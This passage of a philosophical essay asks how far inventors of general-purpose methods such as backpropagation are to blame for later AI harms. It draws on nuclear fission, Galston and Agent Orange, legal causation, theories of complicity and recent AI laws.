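That creates a problem for the standard, because a whole field may be negligent. If nobody in it thinks about misuse, a researcher who doesn't either is behaving like a typical member. An American court faced a similar problem in 1932 in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that lost its barge in a storm and had no working radio to receive weather reports. Few tugboats carried one at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, held the owners liable because a whole trade can lag behind what is reasonable. A scientific community's papers and letters are good evidence of what its members foresaw, but they don't settle what its members should have foreseen.

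According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of *The Responsible Scientist*, Forge holds researchers responsible for what they intend, what they foresee, and sometimes what they fail to foresee. He thinks every scientist should know that science affects people. Whether a scientist should have foreseen a particular outcome depends on whether they were in a position to know about it.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists can never foresee where their research will lead, because both their findings and the uses of those findings are unpredictable. Forge rejects the claim about findings, since scientists usually have a fair idea of what they will find, and he adds that anyone who applies for a patent has to foresee a use. He accepts much of the claim about uses for inventions that combine several separate lines of work. He concludes that scientists can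 sometimes see where their research will lead, but not always. The reviewers call this conclusion rather soft and complain that he treats scientists as isolated individuals and neglects competition, employers and missing information.

Forge's conclusion is soft, but his reason for it fits neural networks well. ChatGPT needed backpropagation, video game chips, attention and an enormous amount of text. In 1986 nobody could have been expected to foresee all of these coming together, though by 2012 some of them visibly had come together.

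Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply a similar standard to developers of civilian AI. They argue that developers are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, whether or not the developers foresaw them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

Trusilo and Danks consider military use of civilian AI foreseeable because it has happened often enough. One of their examples is a battlefield assistant demonstrated by Palantir, which used a freely available language model with 20 billion weights. They found no evidence that the model's developers, EleutherAI, had designed it for war. They add that developers may reduce their responsibility by taking steps to make such uses less likely.

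They raise the obvious objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers. They answer that AI can improve almost every other technology, including weapons. This shows that more is at stake with AI than with hammers, but not that its harmful uses are easier to foresee in any detail. One can predict of either that somebody will use it in a war. They also don't say exactly what counts as "reasonable", and that is most of the difficulty for an inventor who is several steps away from the product.

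### How quickly fission became a weapon

Nuclear fission shows how suddenly a harm can become foreseeable. People had speculated about atomic explosives for decades before it was discovered. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might be waiting for a detonator (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. But nobody knew of a mechanism. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine".

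Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found in December 1938 that uranium seemed to break apart when they bombarded it with neutrons. According to Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission*, no one had been looking for this. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that each splitting nucleus released about 200 million electron volts of energy, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts.

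Whether nuclear fission could make a bomb depended largely on how many further fissions each one caused. A splitting nucleus might also release neutrons, which could split other nuclei. If each fission caused two more, the number of fissions would double at every step, and after 80 doublings it would be about as large as the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If too few neutrons came out, or too many escaped, the reaction would die away.

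Physicists saw this at very different speeds.

- On 25 January 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of a neutron chain reaction about five years earlier, told the banker Lewis Strauss that fission might lead to atomic bombs.
- Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. When he saw the evidence a few hours later, it took him minutes to suggest that it should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.
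- Frisch, who had helped explain fission, didn't think of a chain reaction. When a colleague suggested it, he replied in effect that if it were possible, there would be no uranium deposits left in the ground.
- On 11 February, the magazine *Science News Letter* raised the possibility of explosives, apparently for the first time in print.
- In March and April, teams in Paris and New York found that each split released between two and three and a half neutrons on average.
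- By the end of April, physicists at a meeting in Washington were arguing in front of reporters about how much of the landscape a bomb would destroy, and the German government had held a conference on uranium.

Nobody could reasonably blame Hahn and Strassmann for failing to foresee the bomb before their experiment. But physicists soon recognized the importance of fission. *Nuclear Fission*, an article published in April 1940, remarks that they usually need at least ten years to tell which of a year's discoveries was the most important, but that many had felt sure about fission within weeks. A nuclear physicist who carried on in May 1939, about four months after the experiment, without giving the bomb a thought would have had a much weaker excuse than Hahn and Strassmann.

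Even then, physicists could know about the danger without thinking hard about it. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone at the Washington meeting raising a moral objection to such a weapon. Many physicists assumed it was too far off to matter to them, and that the next generation would build it if anyone did. Niels Bohr said in April that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. He was nearly right about the effort, but the bomb took little more than six years. Physicists also feared that Germany would build one first, which gave them a reason to continue. Some tried to keep their results secret.

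Oppenheimer's claim that no scientist can hope to evaluate what research will produce is therefore too strong. It is true of the years before a discovery, and sometimes for long afterwards, but Oppenheimer himself was a counterexample in February 1939, when he wrote to a colleague that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might blow itself to hell.

### Neural networks in 1986, 2012, 2017 and 2026

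Researchers had given plenty of general warnings about intelligent machines before 1986. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people give a machine a purpose and can't interfere once it has started, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. He had in mind machines that learn, such as a program that could beat its own programmer at draughts. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to rely on artificial neural circuits.

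In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned that machines able to recognise speech would make it much easier to monitor telephone calls. Speech recognition later became the first big commercial success of deep learning.

The inventors could have known in 1986 that successful AI might be dangerous, but not that backpropagation would produce it. The warnings, like Soddy's in 1903, described a danger without a mechanism. The *Nature* paper ended by saying that the procedure was not a plausible model of how brains learn, and that it would be worth looking for one that was. Hinton preferred a different method. A reasonable researcher might have given backpropagation a very small chance of changing the world within their lifetime and would have had little idea how, so ignorance is about as strong an excuse for the inventors in 1986 as it can be for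 anyone.

By 2012, researchers had much less excuse for failing to foresee some harms. AlexNet could sort photographs into a thousand categories, and it was easy to see that a similar network could pick out faces for the police or targets for an army. That November, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said in a 2011 interview that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. His company was one of the bidders at Lake Tahoe. But most researchers still considered superintelligence remote, and AlexNet's ability to classify photographs was little evidence that they were wrong.

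Hinton had thought about misuse by 2015 at the latest. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* article, describes a conversation between him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had published *Superintelligence* the year before. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

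This is difficult to reconcile with his statement ten years later that he wasn't very aware of the risks. He most likely meant different risks. In 2015 he knew about the risk from oppressive governments, but still thought superintelligence was many decades away. His claim of ignorance may therefore hold for superintelligence but not for surveillance. When people say they didn't know the risks of a general-purpose method, it is worth asking which risks they mean.

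The inventors of the transformer knew that it was general. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) tested it mainly on translation, but included plans to extend it to images, audio and video. Other researchers were already working out how criminals might use AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) described automated fraud tailored to each victim and imitation of people's voices. It drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, four months before the transformer paper came out. The transformer's inventors could have foreseen these crimes in outline. It was much harder to foresee that the same design, trained to predict text on a huge scale, would answer questions and write computer programs.

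In 2026, hardly anyone in the field can claim not to know what AI might be used for. Bengio has chaired an international report that covers malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. Companies read new papers as soon as they appear and can try out a promising method within weeks. A researcher still can't know whether a particular method will matter, and most don't. Someone who writes one of the thousands of papers on training neural networks may reasonably think that it will have no noticeable effect, and will usually be right. But someone who has just found a way to make training ten times cheaper has more reason to expect that it will matter, as physicists did with fission in the spring of 1939.

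### Certain misuse and an unknown balance

The inventor of a general-purpose method can foresee less than the physicists who studied fission could. Once those physicists knew that fission releases neutrons, they knew what kind of weapon to expect and roughly what it would do. A general-purpose method is almost certain both to harm and to help people, but its inventor can't infer from this who will be affected, how, or whether the harm will be larger than the benefit.

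Suppose an inventor knew that a method would do 100 units of good and between 50 and 150 units of harm. The inventor would be certain of serious harm but still wouldn't know whether the world would be better off with the method. The real range of uncertainty is far wider.

The philosopher James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of almost anything they do. He imagines a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any act affects which people are born later, and the effects spread for centuries. Lenman concludes that the total consequences of an act can't be what makes it right or wrong, but not that people may ignore the consequences they can foresee.

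Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these cases are harmless. If the bandit has no reason to think that sparing the woman is more likely to lead to a tyrant than to a great doctor, he can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out and do the kind thing. The troublesome cases are those with specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. Backpropagation is one of the troublesome cases. There were good reasons to expect both better medicine and better surveillance, and the fact that nobody could weigh these effects against each other didn't mean they cancelled out.

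Because of this kind of uncertainty, inventors can't fairly be accused of failing to foresee that AI would do more harm than good. They also deserve less credit if it does more good than harm, since they couldn't have known that either. But the uncertainty doesn't excuse ignoring a particular harm that an inventor can foresee and could easily make less likely, just as drivers who can't know the long-term effects of a journey still have to check their brakes.

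### Regret without fault

In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel describes a driver who has neglected his brakes. If the road stays clear, the driver is guilty of a little carelessness and nobody thinks much about it. If a child runs out and the brakes fail, he has killed a child through negligence. Most people blame him far more in the second case, even though he was equally careless in both and the child appeared by chance. Nagel calls it moral luck when people judge someone for things that depend partly on factors beyond that person's control. He finds this practice hard to justify but also hard to give up.

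Inventors are exposed to an extreme form of moral luck. Imagine two researchers in 2012 who each publish a method for recognising images, and who are equally careless about surveillance. One method becomes the basis of a police state's cameras, while the other is forgotten because it is slightly slower. Philosophers who think only the quality of a person's choices matters, such as Khoury and Zimmerman, would blame the two equally. Most people wouldn't, and they wouldn't give the two equal credit if the first method had led to a cure instead.

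In his essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander doesn't, however sorry the bystander is, because the driver was the one who hit the child. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret, and it often comes with a wish to make amends. Other people will rightly tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed too quickly.

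Hinton denies guilty regret. He admits to a "bit of regret" about how fast AI is arriving, but anyone might regret that, so it isn't quite agent-regret. His wish that he had thought about safety earlier is closer to agent-regret because it is about his own conduct. His campaigning since 2023 also looks like an attempt to make amends, though he has described it more modestly.

In Stockholm, Hinton said that in the same circumstances he would do the same again. Williams's lorry driver, who hits a child despite driving properly, could say this too and still feel terrible. The comparison is fair for Hinton in 1986, but less so for his later work, when he had foreseen at least one harm. He told Bostrom that he expected governments to terrorise people with AI, but he carried on because the work was too sweet to stop.

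## Do the free choices of deployers relieve the inventor?

An inventor who foresaw a harm can still say that somebody else chose to cause it. Jay Keasling, a biologist at Berkeley, gave this defence after his team engineered yeast to make a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin. The yeast threatened the livelihoods of tens of thousands of farmers in Asia and Africa who grew the plant previously used to make the drug. Keasling replied that the marketplace decides what gets produced, and said, "What I do is provide more options". *Once the rockets are up, who should care where they come down* reports that a critic compared him to Wernher von Braun in Tom Lehrer's song, who sends rockets up and leaves another department to worry about where they land.

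The comparison with von Braun is harsh, since he built weapons and Keasling was trying to make a medicine. But Keasling's defence is weak, because the yeast was meant to make artemisinin without the plant. Inventors of general-purpose methods have a better claim to this defence, because the people who deploy such a method decide what it is for, as well as whether to use it.

### When a later choice breaks the chain

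Courts often have to decide whether one person's choice ends another person's responsibility. They usually ask first whether the defendant's act contributed to the harm, and then whether it did so in a way that matters to the law. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a stabbing victim who would survive if he reached hospital, but drowns when a bridge collapses under the ambulance. The attacker contributed to his death, because the victim was in the ambulance only because of the stabbing. A court would still be unlikely to hold the attacker responsible for the drowning, and lawyers would say that the collapse broke the chain of causation.

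H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this idea in a 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*. They argued that people who ask for the cause of something want to know what was out of the ordinary. A fire needs oxygen, but nobody names oxygen as the cause unless the room was supposed to be free of it. When people trace a harm back to its cause, they stop at an abnormal event or at a person's free, deliberate and informed act. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers checked the theory against psychology experiments and found good support for both principles.

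English courts use almost the same words. In *R v Pagett* (1983), Pagett held a girl in front of him as a shield while he fired at the police, who fired back and killed her. According to tutor2u's *Case*, a third party breaks the chain of causation only if their act is free, deliberate and informed, and so independent of what the accused did. The police were defending themselves, so their shots were not free in this sense, and Pagett remained responsible for the girl's death.

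Nobody forces or tricks the fraudster who clones a man's voice to rob his mother. On Hart and Honoré's account, the fraudster therefore caused her loss and the researcher who published the training method didn't. By the same reasoning, the company that sold the voice system didn't cause it either, even if it knew that criminals were among its customers. Most people who defend inventors want to hold the deployers responsible instead. Barto, for example, blames companies for releasing software without safeguards, but the strong form of the defence would clear many of those companies too.

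The law makes exceptions to avoid this result. In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), young offenders had damaged yachts during an outing that prison staff were supposed to be supervising. The House of Lords decided that the Home Office could be liable, even though the offenders had acted on their own initiative, because the damage was predictable and the staff had custody of them.

Being able to predict harm can't be enough on its own to make someone responsible for it, because anyone who sells kitchen knives can predict that somebody will eventually stab someone with one. The prison staff had a duty to guard against the damage because they could predict it and were also in charge of the offenders. A company that rents out a voice system is in a somewhat similar position, since it can watch how customers use the system and close their accounts. An inventor who has published a method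 has no authority over the people who use it and often doesn't know who they are.

*Causation in the Law* makes another distinction that helps most inventors. It suggests that people who give others a reason to act bear more of the risk than people who give them only an opportunity. An attacker gives doctors a reason to operate, and so will often have to answer for the results even if they operate badly. A burglar gives a dishonest police officer only the opportunity to steal the victim's wallet. The researcher likewise gives the fraudster only an opportunity. Companies are a harder case, because a method that works much better than its rivals gives them a strong commercial reason to adopt it. After AlexNet, Google and Baidu could hardly have ignored neural networks.

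### Answering for a contribution

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues that moral responsibility can extend beyond another person's free choice. He agrees that each person answers for their own acts, but adds that "my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions". When a woman pays a hitman to shoot her enemy, only the hitman kills, but she contributes to the killing and has to justify or excuse her contribution. Gardner calls the hitman the principal and the woman his accomplice.

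Gardner argues that a woman who hires a hitman can cause him to commit murder without reducing him to a mere link in a causal chain, as some people fear. To say that she caused him to commit murder presupposes that he is a responsible agent, since only a responsible agent can commit one. We would deny his responsibility only if we said that she was the killer. Her guilt doesn't reduce his either, because he fired the same shot whether or not somebody paid him. Similarly, a deployer who misuses a method is no less to blame because someone else invented it.

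Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, gives an example loosely based on the TV series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered the lover of Omar, an armed robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist the desire for revenge but freely decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone dead. Under what Anglo-American lawyers call the autonomy doctrine, Omar's free choice would clear Stringer. Blomberg argues, however, that Stringer is as much to blame as if he had shot at Mouzone himself with the same chance of killing him.

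The example convincingly shows that a free choice in the middle of the chain doesn't remove blame by itself. But Stringer planned the murder. Blomberg thinks that a person who brings about somebody else's wrong through recklessness or negligence can also be partly to blame for it. Nearly all inventors could be accused of recklessness or negligence at most. Their best defence is therefore that they didn't intend the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and the deployer's freedom adds less to this defence than it first seems to.

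A deployer's free choice does make some difference to the inventor's responsibility. Gardner points out that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, because they know what they are planning and can stop. He thinks this explains why people rightly pay less attention to wrongs that others might commit. An inventor can take some precautions before publishing, but a fraudster who uses the method can be sure of preventing the fraud by not committing it, and would lose only the money.

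### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Philosophers have traditionally divided harmful conduct into doing harm, such as breaking someone's arm, and allowing it, such as standing by while the arm breaks. Most people think doing harm is harder to justify and leaves a person owing more to the victim. Publishing a method that a fraudster later uses fits neither category, because the researcher didn't defraud anybody but did more than fail to prevent a fraud.

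Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that enabling harm is distinct from both doing and allowing it. On their account, a person does harm when an unbroken causal process runs from their act to the injury. A person enables harm when their act is relevant to the injury but the process isn't complete without something else. A person allows harm when they are connected to it only by something they didn't do. Invention counts as enabling, because the researcher acted but the fraud also needed a product and a fraudster.

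In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people recognise the difference. They ran three online experiments, each with a different group of 240 Americans. Each participant read one of eight short stories, with 30 people per story, in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man named Tom. Another man, John, pushes the cart, fails to stop it with a rock, puts down a rock that keeps Tom from escaping, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. In half of the stories, John knows what will happen and could easily avoid it. In the others, he doesn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

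In the first experiment, participants had to classify John's conduct as either doing or allowing harm. They agreed fairly well about the obvious cases. When John knew what would happen, 83% said that pushing the cart was doing harm and 90% said that failing to stop it was allowing harm. They were divided about removing a rock, which 63% called doing harm when John did it knowingly and 80% called allowing harm when he did it unknowingly.

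The second experiment included "enabling harm" as a third answer. In the third experiment, participants rated how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What John did | Called it enabling (John knew) | Called it enabling (John couldn't have known) | Should compensate (John knew) | Should compensate (John couldn't have known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | 13% | 53% | 6.17 | 4.87 |
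| Failed to stop the cart | 20% | 17% | 4.27 | 2.63 |
| Put a rock in Tom's way | 53% | 77% | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removed the rock that would have stopped the cart | 37% | 63% | 5.87 | 2.50 |

When John knew what would happen, participants thought he owed Tom about as much for moving a rock as for pushing the cart. They thought he owed no more than a bystander for moving the rock if he couldn't have known. Ignorance lowered their ratings of what he owed by about 3.4 points for moving the rock, but by only 1.3 for pushing the cart.

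If people judge inventors the same way, what an inventor knew matters even more than it does for someone who harms people directly. People would treat the inventors of 1986 much like bystanders, but they would be far less lenient towards a researcher who published a method knowing it would help a government spy on its citizens.

The experiments are only a rough guide to inventors, however. No story has a second person who freely decides to hurt Tom, so the results don't show how much a fraudster's choice would reduce the blame on a researcher. John also knows exactly who will get hurt, which no inventor does. When John pushed the cart himself without knowing that Tom was there, 53% of participants said that he enabled the harm. People seem to use "enabled" partly to mean that someone isn't really to blame. If so, arguing that inventors are innocent because they only enabled harm begs the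 question.

### Two theories of complicity

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person complicit in someone else's wrong. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, holds that a person who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for it, even if their own part made no difference. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses his example of the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. One airman more or less may not have changed the number of dead, but each airman has a connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. Kutz thinks the airmen should at least regret and remember it.

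Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, defends this view against Gardner, who thinks an accomplice must actually have contributed something. Kutz's main example is the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda after the September 2001 attacks arguing that the laws against torture didn't apply to many prisoners. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened without them, but he still considers the lawyers complicit because they worked to make the policy possible.

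Kutz's theory is lenient towards inventors who only publish. In the cloned voice case, neither the researcher nor the company joined the fraudster in anything, so the theory makes neither an accomplice to the fraud. But if it was wrong to sell the system without safeguards, everyone who intentionally took part in selling it shares responsibility for that, including any inventor the company employed. On this theory, Hinton's decision to join Google in 2013 matters more than his 1986 paper. The theory's weakness is that who shares responsibility depends heavily on how one describes the shared project. Hinton didn't intend to help build surveillance systems, but he and the people who built them all intended to help make neural networks work.

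Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin put more weight on what a person contributes. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that has, or could have, a causal effect. A person doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, they calculate blame as follows:

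blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, and on whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. Contribution depends on, among other things, how essential the person's part was, how close it was to the harm, and whether it could be undone.

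The same summary contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The researcher contributes to any later harm but may not be to blame for it. The consultants commit the wrong with the regime, so they are more than accomplices.

The cloned voice case is less clear-cut, because the company doesn't want its customers to commit fraud. The two theories would score the researcher and the company roughly like this:

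| Factor | Researcher who published the method | Company that sells the voice system |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to take part in the fraud (Kutz) | No | No |
| Acts voluntarily | Yes | Yes |
| Knows, or should know, about the risk of fraud | No in 1986, in outline today | Yes, and in detail after the first complaints |
| Essential to the fraud | The method is, though someone else might have supplied it | The system is, unless a rival's would do |
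| Close to the fraud | Several steps away | One step away |
| Can undo the contribution | No, once the paper is out | Partly, by closing accounts or withdrawing the system |
| Shares the fraudster's purpose | No | No, though it earns money from the fraudster |

The company does worse than the researcher on almost every factor except reversibility, since the researcher's contribution is more permanent. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, with the badness of the fraud set at 1 and shared purpose at 0. The company might score 0.9 for responsibility and 0.6 for contribution, giving it a blame score of 0.54. A researcher who publishes a similar method today might score 0.5 and 0.2, giving a blame score of 0.10. A researcher who couldn't have known about the danger scores 0 for responsibility, and therefore 0 for blame, however important the method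 turns out to be.

These results are plausible for a single fraud. But a general-purpose method contributes a little to many wrongs. If ten companies sold similar systems and each led to one such fraud, the researcher's total would be 1.0, higher than any one company's. The formula covers one contribution at a time and doesn't settle whether to add them up. Anyone who adds them up should also count the good that others did with the method.

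Lepora and Goodin allow that an accomplice can be more to blame than the principal. *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, a set of reading notes on the book, describes a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. An inventor could likewise be more to blame than a deployer, for instance by hiding a known danger from the company that bought the method, but the deployer normally knows more.

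### The botanist and Agent Orange

Arthur Galston, an American botanist, accepted far more responsibility than he would have under any of these theories. As a doctoral student at the University of Illinois in the early 1940s, he tried to make soybeans flower before winter. Chou explains in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)* that a small amount of the chemical TIBA made them flower sooner, while a large amount made them shed their leaves and die. Galston recorded both effects in his thesis, finished his degree in 1943 and joined the navy the following year.

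Years later, two scientists from Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, told him that his thesis had led them to investigate two related chemicals, the active ingredients of Agent Orange. The US military sprayed Agent Orange on Vietnam to strip the forests that hid enemy soldiers and to destroy crops. *The History, Use, Disposition and Environmental Fate of Agent Orange* (Stellman and Stellman, 2010) puts the total herbicide sprayed on South Vietnam at about 20 million gallons. More than half of this was Agent Orange, which contained dioxin, a highly poisonous contaminant.

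If the Fort Detrick scientists were right, Galston's work contributed to Agent Orange, but perhaps only a little. TIBA wasn't an ingredient of Agent Orange, and *Arthur W. Galston* (University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts & Sciences, 2004) says only that Agent Orange was modelled on it "in part". According to Meselson, a Harvard biologist who later campaigned with Galston, the army began a large project in 1944 to screen chemicals for use against plants. By late 1945 it had tested about a thousand substances on crops, and the two chemicals that later went into Agent Orange were among the most effective. A project of that size might well have found them without Galston's thesis.

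He wasn't to blame under any of the theories, and his blame is zero on Lepora and Goodin's formula. Army chemists, generals and presidents made free and informed choices after him. He didn't intend to take part in chemical warfare, and a student trying to help farmers in Illinois could hardly have foreseen it.

Galston nevertheless spent years trying to stop the spraying. In August 1966 he drafted a resolution for a meeting of plant physiologists, and it went to President Johnson as a petition. It warned that the defoliants could harm people, animals and the environment, and that destroying crops would mainly hurt women and children. The petition failed, but he and others kept pressing the government to test the chemicals. When laboratory studies linked Agent Orange to birth defects in rodents, Galston and Meselson took the results to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, whom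 Galston knew from Caltech. The spraying of Agent Orange ended soon afterwards. Galston went on to teach bioethics at Yale.

When he was 85, he told an audience in Connecticut, "I feel this responsibility." Lambeck, who reported the lecture for the *Connecticut Post*, thought he sounded like a man trying to make amends. He told would-be scientists that anything they did might one day be used to hurt people. "Look at me — I was a botanist," he said. This is close to what Williams calls agent-regret, which a person can feel without having done anything wrong.

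Galston had good reasons to act, whatever he felt. He understood what plant hormones do, his colleagues had elected him president of their society, and he knew the US president's science adviser. Few people could have opposed the spraying as effectively. Any plant physiologist with the same knowledge and connections would have had much the same duty, even without having written about defoliation. The thesis mattered mostly because it made Galston pay attention and gave him a story that people listened to. So he may have been right that he had a responsibility, but it was a duty to help rather than blame for what the army had done.

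### Whom the law binds

AI laws put nearly all their duties on companies that build or use AI systems. The European Union's AI Act binds "providers", who put a system or model on the market, and "deployers", who use one in their work. Publishing a paper about a training method doesn't make someone a provider or a deployer. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

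Singhal (2026) explains in *The Conscience Fallacy* how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks during development, release and use. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee them, although legislators have postponed those duties until at least December 2027. The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive so that people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its provider, much as they could from the maker of a faulty car. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a business, which protects many researchers who give their code away.

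American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect in 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws places duties on the researchers who invented the methods these companies use.

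In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

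This division often matches blame, because companies are closer to the harm than inventors and know more about it. But it seems to be based mainly on who is able to act. None of the three state laws covers a small firm that carelessly sells a voice-cloning system to criminals, while a huge and careful developer has to comply with all of them. A revenue threshold measures a company's ability to pay for audits and safety staff, which has little to do with how badly it has behaved. The laws mostly assign forward-looking responsibilities, which don't require anyone to have done wrong.

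The lawsuit is more mixed. The leaders' warnings are evidence of what they knew, which matters for blame, but Hinton has given similar warnings and isn't a defendant. The nonprofits want a court to stop the development of the most advanced models, and an order against a retired professor wouldn't do that.

Singhal thinks that laws like these don't trace responsibility far enough. He would extend it to the people who supply a model's training data, rank its answers, write its principles and set its safety thresholds, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. He leaves out whoever invented the training method, because the method supplies a procedure, while much of a model's judgment comes from people's data and rankings. That reason is fair when a chatbot gives bad advice, but it is less convincing when the harm comes from how powerful AI has become, because much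 of that power comes from better methods.

A legal exemption also doesn't show that a person is morally blameless. Gardner notes that lawmakers have to consider people's freedom when they decide how much of the morality of complicity to enforce. Blomberg likewise allows that the autonomy doctrine might be a sensible legal policy, but rejects it as an account of who is to blame. Lawmakers have good reasons to leave basic research alone, since most of it is harmless and officials would be bad at identifying the exceptions. Those reasons would still apply if a few researchers were reckless.

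## Is it an excuse that somebody else would have done it?

A researcher who can't shift the blame to deployers can still say that somebody else would have made the same discovery. The best statement of this defence comes from a conversation between two physicists about whether Otto Hahn, one of the chemists who discovered fission, was to blame for the atomic bomb.

In August 1945 Hahn was a prisoner in an English country house with Werner Heisenberg, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and several other German scientists. A British officer told him that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. According to the officer's report, which appears in GHDI, a collection of documents on German history, Hahn felt that he was to blame, and it took a good deal of alcohol to calm him down. He said he had contemplated suicide when he first realised what his discovery could lead to.

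Heisenberg describes in his memoir *Physics and Beyond* how he and Weizsäcker discussed Hahn's responsibility. He published the book in 1969, so he was reconstructing the conversation more than twenty years later. Both men had also worked on Germany's uranium project, which gave them a personal interest in the answer.

Weizsäcker distinguished discoverers, who usually can't predict the practical consequences of their work, from inventors, who have a definite practical goal and ought to be able to judge whether it is a good one. Galvani and Volta had no idea that their work would lead to electrical engineering, and he denied that they bore "the slightest responsibility" for it, in a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Carl von Weizsäcker*. But he partly excused inventors too, because they act for society. The inventor of the telephone knew that people wanted to communicate faster,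 and the inventor of firearms was more or less following the orders of a society that wanted to be stronger in war.

The two men also thought that individual scientists were replaceable, and that if Hahn hadn't discovered fission, somebody else soon would have. They concluded that the person who happens to make a discovery bears no more responsibility for its consequences than the others who might have made it. It was reasonable to call Hahn replaceable since, as Physics Today recounts, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris were studying the same puzzling results from uranium.

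In *Zur Verantwortungsfrage in den Naturwissenschaften*, the German philosopher Hans Lenk finds the distinction between discoverers and inventors plausible but too simple. He points out that practical inventions such as dynamite and the combustion engine also have good and bad uses, and that in fields like genetics nobody can neatly separate basic research from technical development. Backpropagation doesn't fit the distinction either. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams resembled Hahn in 1986 because they had no product in mind, but they also resembled the inventor of the telephone because they published a procedure for getting something done.

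Applied researchers can also say that somebody else would have done the work, because they have rivals too. The same claim can be made about whole countries. Lenk quotes a 1994 interview in which Rudolf Mößbauer, a Nobel laureate in physics, said that nobody has any responsibility at all in basic research, and that if Germany stopped doing science it would simply continue somewhere else. If the second statement excuses German scientists, it also excuses scientists in every other country.

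### The argument in steps

The replacement excuse is easier to assess as a series of steps. Suppose that an inventor's method contributed to some harm.

1. If the inventor hadn't published the method, somebody else would have published it at about the same time.
2. Deployers would then have used it in the same way, so the harm would have happened anyway.
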